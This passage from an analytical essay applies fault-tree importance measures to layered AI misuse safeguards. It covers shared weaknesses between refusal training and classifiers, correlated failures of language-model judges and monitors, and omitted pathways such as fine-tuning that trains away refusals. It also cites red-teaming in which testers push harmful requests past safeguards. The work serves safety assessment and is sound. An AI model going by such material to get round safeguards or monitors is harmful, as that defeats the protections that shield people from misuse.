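*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which monitoring does count. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one is for a hypothetical AI assistant. The paper defines a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Testers try to get harmful requests past refusal training and the classifiers together, while the developer records how long this takes. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it instead tells the tester and adds time to their score, based on a separate test of how hard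 it is to get a new account.

In this design, monitoring reduces risk by slowing attackers down, so fewer persist long enough to succeed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make if a few requests can cause significant harm. In that case, M is no longer an input to the AND gate.

Real attackers may include both kinds. An analyst can represent the mixture by adding an event, S, meaning that one answer is enough for this attacker. The harm then requires R and C to fail and either S or M to happen. If S has an invented probability of 0.25, M's FV is 0.40 and its RAW is 2.2, between the values in the two simpler trees. M's importance now depends heavily on how many answers attackers need, which no test of the monitoring system would reveal.

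Safeguards that refer decisions to a person raise the same problem of definition. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Yang ran 1,119 proposed actions past a set of fixed rules and four language models acting as judges. Among the 560 actions that deserved blocking, one judge sent 47 to human review. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if review counts as catching the action and 9.8 percent if it doesn't. Five conclusions reversed depending on this choice, and Yang had no data on whether a human reviewer would have stopped those actions. Anyone building a fault tree has to make the same choice to define the event "the monitor fails".

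### A weakness shared by two safeguards

Suppose M is back under the AND gate, and refusal training and the classifier share a weakness, J, with an invented probability of 0.01. For instance, both may have learned from the same examples, with the same gaps. Each safeguard now fails if J occurs or if one of its own weaknesses does.

```
Harmful request succeeds (OR)
├── All three serving safeguards fail (AND)
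│   ├── Refusal training fails (OR)        total 0.1
│   │   ├── J: shared weakness             0.01
│   │   └── R′: its own weaknesses         0.0909
│   ├── Output classifier fails (OR)       total 0.05
│   │   ├── J: shared weakness             0.01
│   │   └── C′: its own weaknesses         0.0404
│   └── M: account monitoring fails        0.2
└── W: weight security fails               0.0005
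```

J appears twice in the drawing but is one event. The probabilities of R′ and C′ keep the totals at 0.1 and 0.05, so a developer who tested each safeguard separately would get the same results as before. The minimal cut sets are {J, M}, {R′, C′, M} and {W}. The probability that refusal training and the classifier both fail is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909 × 0.0404 = 0.0136

Without J it was 0.005. The top-event probability rises to 0.0032, slightly more than double the original.

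The table compares the three trees. In the last two columns, the rows for R and C show only their own weaknesses, R′ and C′.

| Failure | FV, original | RAW, original | FV, M outside | RAW, M outside | FV, with J | RAW, with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: refusal training | 0.667 | 7.0 | 0.910 | 9.2 | 0.228 | 3.3 |
| C: output classifier | 0.667 | 13.7 | 0.910 | 18.3 | 0.228 | 6.4 |
| M: account monitoring | 0.667 | 3.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.845 | 4.4 |
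| J: shared weakness | – | – | – | – | 0.620 | 62 |
| W: weight security | 0.333 | 667 | 0.091 | 182 | 0.155 | 310 |

Monitoring now has the highest FV in the tree, because it is the only safeguard left if J occurs. Its RAW of 4.4 now also exceeds the RAW of refusal training's own weaknesses, which is 3.3. J has a RAW of 62, although it accounts for only a tenth of refusal training's failures and a fifth of the classifier's. Reliability engineers call an event like J a common cause failure, and the three-valve failure in NEI's example is another.

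Refusal training looks less important, with its RAW falling from 7.0 to 3.3, mainly because the system is riskier even with refusal training on. If the developer switched off refusal training, the top-event probability would be 0.0105 in both trees. RAW divides that figure by the current risk, which J has more than doubled.

Scoring whole safeguards doesn't settle which is most important, because J, the shared weakness, belongs to both refusal training and the classifier. Whichever of the two the analyst counts J as part of has an FV of 0.845, the same as monitoring's, and a RAW of 62. The RAW of 3.3 is the right figure for deciding whether to switch refusal training off, and 62 is the right one for what happens if an attacker finds J.

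These two changes to the tree would have opposite effects on a monitoring budget. In the original tree, halving the failure probability of R, C or M reduces the risk equally. With M outside the gate, money spent on monitoring does nothing to prevent the harm. With J in the tree, halving M's failure probability lowers the top-event probability from 0.0032 to 0.0019, while halving J's lowers it to 0.0022 and halving that of R′ or C′ lowers it only to 0.0029. All three trees use the same failure rates for the four safeguards. Making both changes at once would give a top-event probability of 0.0141, more than nine times the original.

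A value of J below 0.01 is enough to change the order. Monitoring's RAW passes that of R′ when J reaches 0.0058, or about one attack in 170, and passes that of C′ when J reaches 0.017.

The result also depends on which safeguards J defeats. If J defeated monitoring too, J would be a minimal cut set by itself, and the FV of monitoring's own weaknesses would be 0.063 with M's total kept at 0.2. An event with a probability of 0.01 can therefore put monitoring at the top of the FV ranking or near the bottom, depending on which boxes the analyst connects it to.

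### Independence as a factual claim

An analyst who multiplies 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 under the AND gate assumes that the safeguards fail independently. This would mean, for example, that the classifier misses 5 percent of the attacks that get past refusal training, the same share it misses overall. A developer can check this by collecting those attacks and counting how many the classifier misses. In the tree with J, it would miss 13.6 percent of them.

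Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards facing the same input, with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their failures:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Plain multiplication is the special case in which ρ is 0. In the example, J produces a correlation of 0.13, which most people would call weak, yet it makes a joint failure 2.7 times as likely. The product p₁p₂ is so small that even a weak correlation can add more than that to the probability of joint failure.

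Layered safeguards are still useful when their failures are dependent. With J in the tree, 10 percent of attacks get past refusal training, and 1.4 percent get past both refusal training and the classifier. If the two safeguards failed independently, 0.5 percent would get past both.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much can depend on whether safety techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, that probability is 0.1.

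Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities. They judged that the same five conditions might defeat all three of the techniques that are relatively cheap to adopt, including training on human feedback. Their analysis is exploratory and rests on argument rather than tests. They conclude that research should often favour techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques, even over more reliable ones. The example tree gives this view some support, because monitoring is the least reliable of its four safeguards but gains the most importance when the other two serving safeguards share a weakness.

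### Evidence that AI safeguards fail together

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" for general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers increasingly deploy layered defences, but that doesn't show whether the layers are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote in August 2026 that nobody had measured independence for any pair of language model safeguards.

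Much of the earlier evidence is about language models in general, which is relevant because many classifiers and monitors are language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

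An AND gate instead requires the rate at which two safeguards are both wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a figure closer to this rate. All nine language models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

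Yang's measurements are closest to the example, because they compare different kinds of safeguard on the same actions. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent of the actions that deserved blocking, and one AI judge missed 10.5 percent. Of those actions, 1.3 percent got past both, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. For two AI judges that each missed 10.5 percent, the expected rate was 1.1 percent, but 5.2 percent got past both. In the example's terms, a shared weakness with a probability of about 0.05, nearly half of each judge's miss rate, would explain that result. Yang used fixed collections of actions, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards, so the good result for the rules may not hold against someone who studies them.

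Yang also found that a safeguard can improve without helping the system. Extra rules cut the rule layer's own misses by 20 percent, but a stack of the rules and three judges still let through the same actions. Among the actions that got past the judges, the extra rules caught only ones that the old rules already caught. A fault tree with independent inputs would have shown the probability of the whole cut set falling by 20 percent.

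Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two openly available models and distinguished three meanings of "failing together". First, two safeguards may let through the same harmful goals when an attacker can adapt to each one separately. Second, they may fail on the same input. Third, an attacker may beat the whole stack. The rate of one kind of failure can't be substituted for the rate of another. The example's probabilities refer to an attacker's whole effort, so its AND gate needs the third rate. When Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that rate from tests of single safeguards, the estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

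Their data also suggest that safeguards can fail together without sharing a flaw. On the main test model, leaving out the strongest safeguard, harmful goals that got past one safeguard tended to get past another, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 for each pair. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. Adjusting for how easy each goal was removed 71 percent of the average correlation between those safeguard pairs.

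Differences in attack difficulty affect the ranking differently from J. Suppose that half of all attacks are hard to stop and half are easy. On the hard ones, R, C and M fail with invented probabilities of 0.18, 0.09 and 0.36. On the easy ones, they fail with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.04. The averages are still 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, and the failures are independent within each half. All three now fail together with probability 0.0029, nearly three times the original 0.001 and slightly more than in the tree with J. But they remain in a single cut set, so their FV scores stay tied at 0.85 and monitoring doesn't move ahead. This tree also has no J to repair.

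An analyst would therefore want to know how much of the measured correlation comes from difficulty. Yang's estimates for pairs of AI judges ranged from 32 to 62 percent, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses, and the data couldn't narrow that range. The measurements are good evidence against multiplying the failure rates of similar AI safeguards, but they don't yet show which tree should replace the simple one.

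Some dependence may come from how developers build the safeguards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if AI models write software, defend it and test it, all three stages can share blind spots. The arguments in safety cases can have a similar problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that doubts about such an argument may depend on one another, so that if one proves justified, another is more likely to be. It calls for further work on how to combine these doubts.

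### When independence is a fair approximation

Dependence among rare failures usually matters much more under an AND gate than under an OR gate, so assuming independence until someone finds a shared weakness is a reasonable simplification for some parts of the original tree but not others. The top OR gate joins {R, C, M}, with a probability of 0.001, to {W}, with a probability of 0.0005. However strongly these depend on each other, the top-event probability must lie between 0.001 and 0.0015. Under the AND gate, the same failure rates for R, C and M allow any probability from 0 to 0.05, and the upper limit is 50 times the value under independence.

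Independence is also more plausible for safeguards that work in different ways. Yang's rules match patterns in the text of an action and use no model output, and Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes a similar separation at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the ATLAS detector has a dedicated safety system that can put equipment into a safe state without relying on the routine controls. In the example, account monitoring is more likely to be independent than the classifier if the monitoring relies on patterns of behaviour and human investigators instead of another model's reading of the same text.

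Even then, the shared weakness has to be rare compared with the product of the failure rates, which is a much stricter test than being rare compared with either one. For R and C, the product is 0.005, so J would have to be below about 0.0006 to keep the error in their joint failure probability below 10 percent. The test also gets harder as safeguards improve. With R at 0.1 and C at 0.05, a J of about 1 in 170 doubles the probability that both fail. If both safeguards were ten times as reliable, a J of about 1 in 20,000 would double it. Assuming independence is therefore safer for weak safeguards than for strong ones, but developers are most likely to rely on the multiplied figure when it is very small.

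Confirming independence takes a lot of data. Yang's 560 cases would have been too few to confirm it for three of the four pairings of rules with a judge, even if their failures had been independent. A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing refusal training and the classifier together, as Clymer and colleagues propose, and entering the joint failure rate in the tree as one basic event. The top-event probability then doesn't depend on whether their failures are independent. But the developer can't use the tree to rank the two safeguards without also testing the system with each one switched off in turn.

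## Which pathways to harm are included

The example tree has only two pathways to harm, one through the three serving safeguards and one through stolen weights. Leaving out any other pathway has the same effect on the scores as giving it a probability of zero. Adding a missing pathway may shrink the scores of all the existing safeguards together (dilution) or change their ranking (reordering).

### Dilution

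Suppose the analyst suspects there are routes to harm that nobody has thought of, and adds a residual event, U, to stand for all of them. U sits directly under the top OR gate and has an invented probability of 0.005, and none of the four safeguards affects it. The minimal cut sets are now {R, C, M}, {W} and {U}, and the top-event probability rises from 0.0015 to 0.0065.

The Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) of refusal training (R), the classifier (C) and monitoring (M) falls from 0.667 to 0.154 because their cut set, whose probability is still 0.001, is now a smaller share of the total. Monitoring's risk achievement worth (RAW) falls from 3.7 to 1.6. Losing monitoring still adds about 0.004 to the top-event probability, but that probability is now more than four times as high before the loss. Birnbaum scores fall by only half a percent because they measure differences in top-event probability.

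Refusal training, the classifier and monitoring still tie on FV, and the classifier still has the highest RAW (3.9), followed by refusal training (2.4) and monitoring. Halving monitoring's failure probability still lowers the top-event probability by about 0.0005, but that is now 8 percent of the total risk, down from a third.

Like splitting, dilution can push a safeguard below a fixed threshold. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) describes a scheme that rates a component's significance as very high if both its FV and its RAW exceed their thresholds, and high if only one does. It cites thresholds of 0.01 for FV and 2 for RAW. Under this scheme, the residual event moves monitoring from very high to high, and a residual of 0.0025 would be enough to do this. Refusal training would also drop to high at 0.0074, and the classifier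 at 0.017. Under the criteria in the reactor safeguards committee's letter, a residual of 0.009 would take both monitoring and refusal training out of the high-importance group, although both work as well as before.

Leaving out a pathway has the opposite effect. If the analyst forgets that someone could steal the weights, {R, C, M} is the only cut set. R, C and M then each have an FV of 1, so each appears to be involved in all of the risk, when the true figure is two thirds. Their RAWs rise to 10, 20 and 5. Weight security (W) has no score, although it had by far the highest RAW in the original tree.

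### Reordering

Now suppose the company also runs a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of the model on their own examples. An attacker could use it to train away the refusals. The company doesn't run its classifier on these copies, so only account monitoring can stop the attacker in time. This misuse is event F, with an invented probability of 0.02. The minimal cut sets are now {R, C, M}, {F, M} and {W}, and the top-event probability is 0.0055.

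The table compares the original tree with the two enlarged ones. The tree with F doesn't include U.

| Failure | FV, original | RAW, original | FV, with U | RAW, with U | FV, with F | RAW, with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: refusal training | 0.667 | 7.0 | 0.154 | 2.4 | 0.183 | 2.6 |
| C: output classifier | 0.667 | 13.7 | 0.154 | 3.9 | 0.183 | 4.4 |
| M: account monitoring | 0.667 | 3.7 | 0.154 | 1.6 | 0.909 | 4.6 |
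| W: weight security | 0.333 | 667 | 0.077 | 154 | 0.091 | 183 |
| U: residual event | – | – | 0.770 | 154 | – | – |
| F: fine-tuning misuse | – | – | – | – | 0.730 | 37 |

The trees with U and F have similar top-event probabilities but lead to different advice about monitoring. With F in the tree, monitoring has an FV of 0.91, five times that of refusal training or the classifier. Its RAW, previously the lowest of the three, is now the highest. Halving monitoring's failure probability lowers the top-event probability from 0.0055 to 0.0030, while doing the same for refusal training or the classifier lowers it only to 0.0050.

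The cut set {F, M} has the same form as {J, M} in the tree with a shared weakness. A developer might find J by testing refusal training and the classifier together. But F involves no defect in either one, because the attacker bypasses both, so no amount of testing on the main service would reveal it.

Monitoring's lead on RAW is narrow and depends on F's probability. Monitoring overtakes refusal training when that probability reaches 0.0062 and the classifier when it reaches 0.0184. On Birnbaum importance, monitoring overtakes the classifier at 0.0148. If F's probability were 0.016, monitoring would rank ahead of the classifier on Birnbaum importance but behind it on RAW. On FV, monitoring ranks ahead of both as soon as F's probability is above zero, because the three safeguards are tied without F.

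### When an added pathway can change the order

A pathway can only rescale the existing scores if it shares no events with the existing tree and is independent of it. Let P be the old top-event probability and u the probability of the new pathway. Then:

New P = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − P)

New FV = FV × P ÷ new P

New RAW − 1 = (RAW − 1) × (1 − u) × P ÷ new P

New Birnbaum = Birnbaum × (1 − u)

Each of the last three lines multiplies the old score by a factor that is the same for every event in the old tree, so the ranking of those events does not change. Adding the residual event, with probability 0.005, reduces both FV and the amount by which RAW exceeds 1 to 23 percent of their old values, and reduces Birnbaum importance to 99.5 percent of its old value.

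Adding a pathway that shares events with the tree can change how the safeguards rank. It does so by raising the scores of the safeguards it depends on and usually lowering the scores of those it avoids. But a pathway can share events with the tree and still change no scores. For example, if fine-tuning misuse also had to get past refusal training and the classifier, its cut set would be {F, R, C, M}. This contains the cut set {R, C, M}, so it isn't minimal, and no score would change as long as the safeguards fail on the same occasions on both routes.

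In larger trees, a new pathway can reorder safeguards that it doesn't include. Suppose an invented tree has the cut sets {A, B} and {D, E}, where A and D have probabilities of 0.01, B has 0.1 and E has 0.095. A's Birnbaum score is 0.100 and D's is 0.095. Adding a pathway {G, B}, in which G has a probability of 0.1, lowers A's score to 0.090 and D's only to 0.094. A now ranks below D because preventing A does not help when B and G both happen. Checking only the safeguards named in the new pathway would miss this. FV would not show the change in order, because A and D are in the same cut sets as before.

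### Missing pathways in nuclear guidance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks plant operators to check, before they rank equipment, that their models include all important modes of operation, such as low power and shutdown, and hazards from outside the plant. This guidance appears in an appendix on the use of importance measures in NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2011), and remains in the 2018 revision.

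The appendix also covers pathways that the analyst drew but the software dropped, since programs often discard minimal cut sets whose probability is below a chosen limit. The NRC wants the remaining sets to account for at least 95 percent of the frequency of core damage. In the example, a limit of 0.0006 would discard {W} and keep only 67 percent of the risk, so the model would fail this test. But the test compares the shortened model with the full one, so it cannot detect a pathway missing from both.

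People can easily mistake equipment without a score for unimportant equipment. The NRC holds that anything the analysts considered when they built the model could be significant, even if they later screened it out or assumed it was reliable. Under NEI's draft guideline, by contrast, a system that a plant's model of internal events doesn't evaluate becomes a candidate for the low-significance category for those events. The operator then repeats the assessment for fire, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown, and a panel reviews the result. These extra assessments protect against a gap in one model only if another model covers the missing role. In the example tree without W, no other model could give weight security a score.

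The NRC also objects to using the same importance thresholds at every plant. It argues that the cut-off between low and high significance should depend on the plant's baseline risk, because the change in risk is what matters. Adjusting the threshold this way would solve the problem with monitoring's RAW of 1.6. The residual event raised the baseline, so the threshold would have to fall from 2 to about 1.2 to catch the same absolute increase in risk.

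An operator with an incomplete model can extend it, show that the missing part is too small to matter, apply stricter limits to the part it has modelled, or narrow the decision. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a plant whose model leaves out accidents during shutdown. If the operator's proposed change doesn't affect any equipment needed during shutdown, the gap doesn't matter for that decision. Similarly, a developer whose tree leaves out fine-tuning could relax monitoring only for accounts without access to the fine-tuning service, because the tree has the right pathways for those accounts.

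### Pathways drawn with cautious assumptions

An analyst can also include a pathway but model it more roughly than the rest, usually erring toward overstating the risk. Drouin and colleagues describe an example from models of fires at nuclear plants. To give a safety system credit for working during a fire, analysts have to find out where its cables run. To save work, they sometimes skip this step for some systems and treat them as disabled by the fire.

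Giving no credit to a safeguard whose effect is uncertain makes the estimate of total risk cautious, but it can mislead a ranking. In the example, an analyst who isn't sure whether monitoring would notice fine-tuning misuse might give it no credit. F then becomes a cut set by itself, with a probability of 0.02. The top-event probability rises to 0.021, about four times the value with monitoring included. Monitoring's FV falls from 0.91 to 0.047 and its RAW from 4.6 to 1.2. The cautious assumption has turned a reordering pathway into a diluting one, so monitoring looks almost irrelevant even though it is the safeguard that matters most against fine-tuning misuse.

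Drouin and colleagues warn that treating one hazard conservatively can hide the real contributors to risk and can bias importance measures. The NRC is particularly concerned about this when operators combine models of different hazards that are not equally realistic. The direct remedy is to replace conservative numbers with realistic ones, but this takes the work that the analysts were trying to avoid.

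NEI's practice of assessing each hazard separately avoids some of this distortion, because a badly overstated fire risk cannot lower the scores for internal events. If the analyst in the example scored the two pathways separately, R, C and M would each have an FV of 1 on the main pathway, and M would also have an FV of 1 on the fine-tuning pathway. These scores show which safeguards each pathway depends on, but not that the fine-tuning pathway is four times as likely to lead to harm. The analyst also cannot add the scores together, because M's total would be 2 and an FV cannot exceed 1. Drouin and colleagues make the same point about importance scores from separate hazard models.

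### Detected failures in a reactor model

A 2022 study from VTT, a Finnish research centre, measured the effect of restoring one class of failures that a model had left out. The model describes a fictitious digital protection system for a nuclear reactor. The system reads sensors and starts pumps and valves in an accident. When such a system detects a fault in one of its own modules, it may send a false stop signal to the equipment it controls. In an earlier Nordic model, false stop signals from hardware and software failures accounted for 95 percent of the core damage frequency linked to the protection system. An international benchmark based on that model left false signals out.

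Tyrväinen (2022), in *Probabilistic risk assessment studies for digital I&C*, added detected hardware failures, which can cause false signals, to VTT's version of the benchmark model. At first, the false signals could disable only the emergency feedwater system, which supplies water to the reactor when the main supply fails. The added failures made no significant difference, because most of the risk from the protection system came from failures common to its two subsystems. Tyrväinen then added a hypothetical rule that let false signals also disable the emergency core cooling system. Even then, detected failures contributed only 7 percent of the risk linked to the protection system, and 18 percent of the portion of that risk caused by hardware.

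The result was different for initiating events, the events that start an accident. The benchmark covered only accidents that begin with the loss of the main feedwater supply, and it left out the protection system as a possible cause of that loss. When Tyrväinen let false signals stop the main feedwater pumps, these signals contributed 29 percent of the core damage frequency. This figure assumes that detected failures in two of four redundant units are enough to stop the pumps. The contribution falls to 9 percent if three failures are needed and to 2 percent if four are needed.

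One failure common to several units can both start an accident and disable a system that should stop it. Tyrväinen's frequencies imply that when false signals stop the main pumps, emergency feedwater also fails in about 31 percent of cases. The fine-tuning pathway is similar, because the attacker's route avoids some safeguards and only the others can stop the attack. Tyrväinen's study reports shares of risk but doesn't compare how the safety systems rank with and without the added pathway. It is therefore evidence that an omitted pathway can be large, but not that adding it changed the ranking.

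Dilution explains part of the gap between 95 percent in the Nordic model and 7 percent in the extended benchmark. The Nordic model assumes that the system detects every hardware failure in its communication links, while the benchmark assumes that it detects only 80 percent. Undetected link failures are the most important hardware failures in the benchmark. According to Tyrväinen, changing the detection rate mainly affects the risk from undetected failures and has little effect on the absolute risk from detected ones. Detected failures can therefore look dominant or minor depending on what else the model contains.

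Tyrväinen also built a model in which a back-up control system could take over from the protection system. In that model, detected failures accounted for 99 percent of what the protection system's hardware contributed to the failure probability. An undetected failure only passed control to the back-up, but the false stop signal from a detected failure overrode the back-up. When Tyrväinen gave start signals priority over stop signals, the protection system's share of the failure probability fell from 43 percent to 0.1 percent. To judge whether an omitted failure matters, an analyst therefore has to work out which safeguards it would bypass, as well as how often it happens.

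### The size of a residual event

In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition of risk to cover scenarios that an analysis doesn't list. A residual event is the simplest way to include these scenarios in a fault tree. It makes the allowance for them explicit, where it would otherwise be zero, and keeps the top-event probability from looking like a complete estimate. This is useful because people tend to overlook branches that a diagram leaves out, and because published AI risk models differ in the pathways they cover.

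Its probability is much harder to justify. The NRC says that the size of an unanalysed contribution is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine. Drouin and colleagues distinguish between contributors that analysts know about but haven't modelled and contributors that nobody has recognised. An analyst can often rule out a known contributor, such as an avalanche at a desert plant, or calculate an upper limit for it. Neither is possible for an unknown contributor, so the NRC relies on safety margins and other methods outside the model.

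Experience can provide a weak upper limit on the residual. If harm through unforeseen routes had a probability of 0.005 per attacker's effort, a developer would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 600 efforts, so seeing none is some evidence that the residual is below 0.005. Supporting a limit of 0.0005 would take about 6,000 efforts without harm. Both figures assume that the developer would notice the harm and that future attackers will resemble past ones, and neither assumption is safe for routes that nobody has thought of.

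The scores depend heavily on the residual, even within a plausible range. Monitoring has a RAW of 3.0 when the residual is 0.0005 and 1.07 when it is 0.05. Tests of the four safeguards cannot show which residual is closer to the truth.

The analyst can ask how large the residual would have to be to change the decision, instead of choosing a value for it. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019) take a similar approach in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, calling a set of scenarios comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty is small enough to settle whether the system is safe. If the developer in the example would accept a top-event probability of up to 0.01, the system is acceptable as long as the residual is below 0.0085. With a limit of 0.002, the residual would have to be below 0.0005. It is much easier to defend the claim that the residual is below 0.0085 than the claim that it is below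 0.0005, even though the drawn part of the tree is the same.

This approach works for the total risk but not for the ranking. By placing the residual event U alone under the top OR gate, the analyst assumes that none of the existing safeguards would help against an unforeseen attack. Under the rescaling formulas, the order then stays the same whatever value U has.

The ranking depends on which safeguard is assumed to stop unforeseen attacks. If these attacks have a probability of 0.025 and only monitoring can stop them, they still lead to harm with probability 0.005 and the top-event probability is still 0.0065, but monitoring's FV rises from 0.154 to 0.92. If they have a probability of 0.1 and only the classifier can stop them, the classifier's FV is 0.92 and the top-event probability is 0.0064. An analyst could argue that monitoring is more likely to help, because it looks at account behaviour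 and doesn't need to recognise a particular kind of request. The top ranking would then depend on a judgement about attacks that nobody has seen.

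## How the layout of a tree changes the probabilities people give

In the redrawn trees so far, the failure probabilities of the original safeguards stayed fixed where possible, so that changes in the scores came from the structure alone. That is realistic if the probabilities come from test data, but often there are no data and the analyst has to ask people. They usually see the tree, or a list of questions taken from it, before they answer, and what they see affects the numbers they give. Redrawing a tree can then change the ranking by changing the probabilities people give as well as the calculation.

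### The car that fails to start

In the classic experiment, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for the event "a car fails to start" (*Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted 2012). Their later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the instructions and the main figures.

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Most branches listed more specific causes, such as lights left on with the motor off. Participants estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure were due to each branch, and their answers had to add up to 100.

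One group of college students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw pruned versions, each with three of the named branches missing. Everyone was told that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. The table gives the average answers in percent.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
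| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other" if it had absorbed the missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Leaving a cause such as a faulty ignition out of the diagram doesn't make it less likely, so its share should have moved to "all other problems". In the first pruned tree, "all other" gained only 6.2 points instead of 39, or about 16 percent of the missing share. In the second, it gained about 28 percent.

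The answers to the first pruned tree are close to what people would have given if they had ignored the missing branches. Scaling up the full tree's answers for the four remaining branches to total 100 gives 43.2 for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for "all other". All four are within about 1.2 points of the students' answers to the pruned tree.

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with garage mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6 percent. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5 percent, when they should have given it 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics assigned about 41 percent of the pruned branches' share to "all other problems", compared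 with 16 percent for the students. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of that share.

These experiments compared people's answers with those of another group that saw the full tree, not with how often cars actually fail to start for each reason. The results therefore show that at least one set of answers is wrong, but not that the full tree produced the right ones.

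A second study repeated the finding. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged the top event, a starting failure, less likely. So if an analyst leaves out a pathway, people's estimates of the total probability may not reveal the omission.

In their 1978 paper, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Presenting one branch as two separate branches did increase its perceived importance. For the example tree, this suggests that listing five weaknesses underneath the classifier's box would affect its perceived importance less than giving the classifier two boxes beside the other safeguards. Under an OR gate, splitting a safeguard lowers the Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) of each part, but people may respond by giving the whole safeguard a higher failure probability, which would counteract that reduction.

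### Why the leftover branch gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates of "all other problems". The first is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come to mind easily. When a branch is missing, people aren't reminded of its causes. The second is ambiguity about where a problem belongs. If the starting system is missing from the tree, someone might reasonably put a loose cable under "battery" instead of "all other". The third is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes, in which case a low estimate for "all other" would be sensible.

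To separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was and watched participants come up with causes and, separately, sort causes into categories. They traced none of the underestimation to credibility, although participants had clear expectations of what a believable fault tree looks like. Availability contributed broadly, and ambiguity added to the error where categories were unclear, so clearer labels would help with only part of it.

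Another possible cause is partition dependence. People may start by giving every listed branch an equal share and then adjust too little, so that their answers depend on how the list divides the possibilities. Partition dependence alone can't explain the car experiment. An equal share is 14.3 percent with seven branches and 25 percent with four, so this effect could add at most 10.7 points to a branch after pruning, but the battery gained 16.8 points and the ignition system 19.9. Partition dependence does fit the result for the branch that was split in two, because splitting one of seven branches raises its combined starting share from one seventh to two eighths.

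These results suggest that analysts may give too low a probability to the residual event, which is the fault tree's version of "all other problems". In the fine-tuning misuse example, that pathway adds about 0.004 to the top-event probability. An analyst who left the pathway out of the tree should include that 0.004 in the residual event. If they included only 16 to 41 percent of it, as in the car experiments, the top-event probability would be between 0.0021 and 0.0031 instead of 0.0055. This calculation is only an illustration, since the experiments measured shares of a common problem and not small probabilities.

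An obvious remedy is to have people think about what the leftover contains before they give it a probability. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tried this with 32 people trained to plan searches for missing persons. These planners divide a search area into segments, give each one a probability, and assign the remaining probability to the "rest of the world". According to Hill, when planners fail to find a lost person in reasonable time, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and they were too slow to extend it.

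Hill gave the planners a map and a fictional missing deer hunter. At first they put the chance that the hunter was outside the search area at 0.17 on average. Half of them then assigned probabilities to five places where the hunter could have got out, while the other half did the same for five segments inside the area. The first group raised its estimate for the outside from 0.19 to 0.22, and the second lowered its estimate from 0.16 to 0.14.

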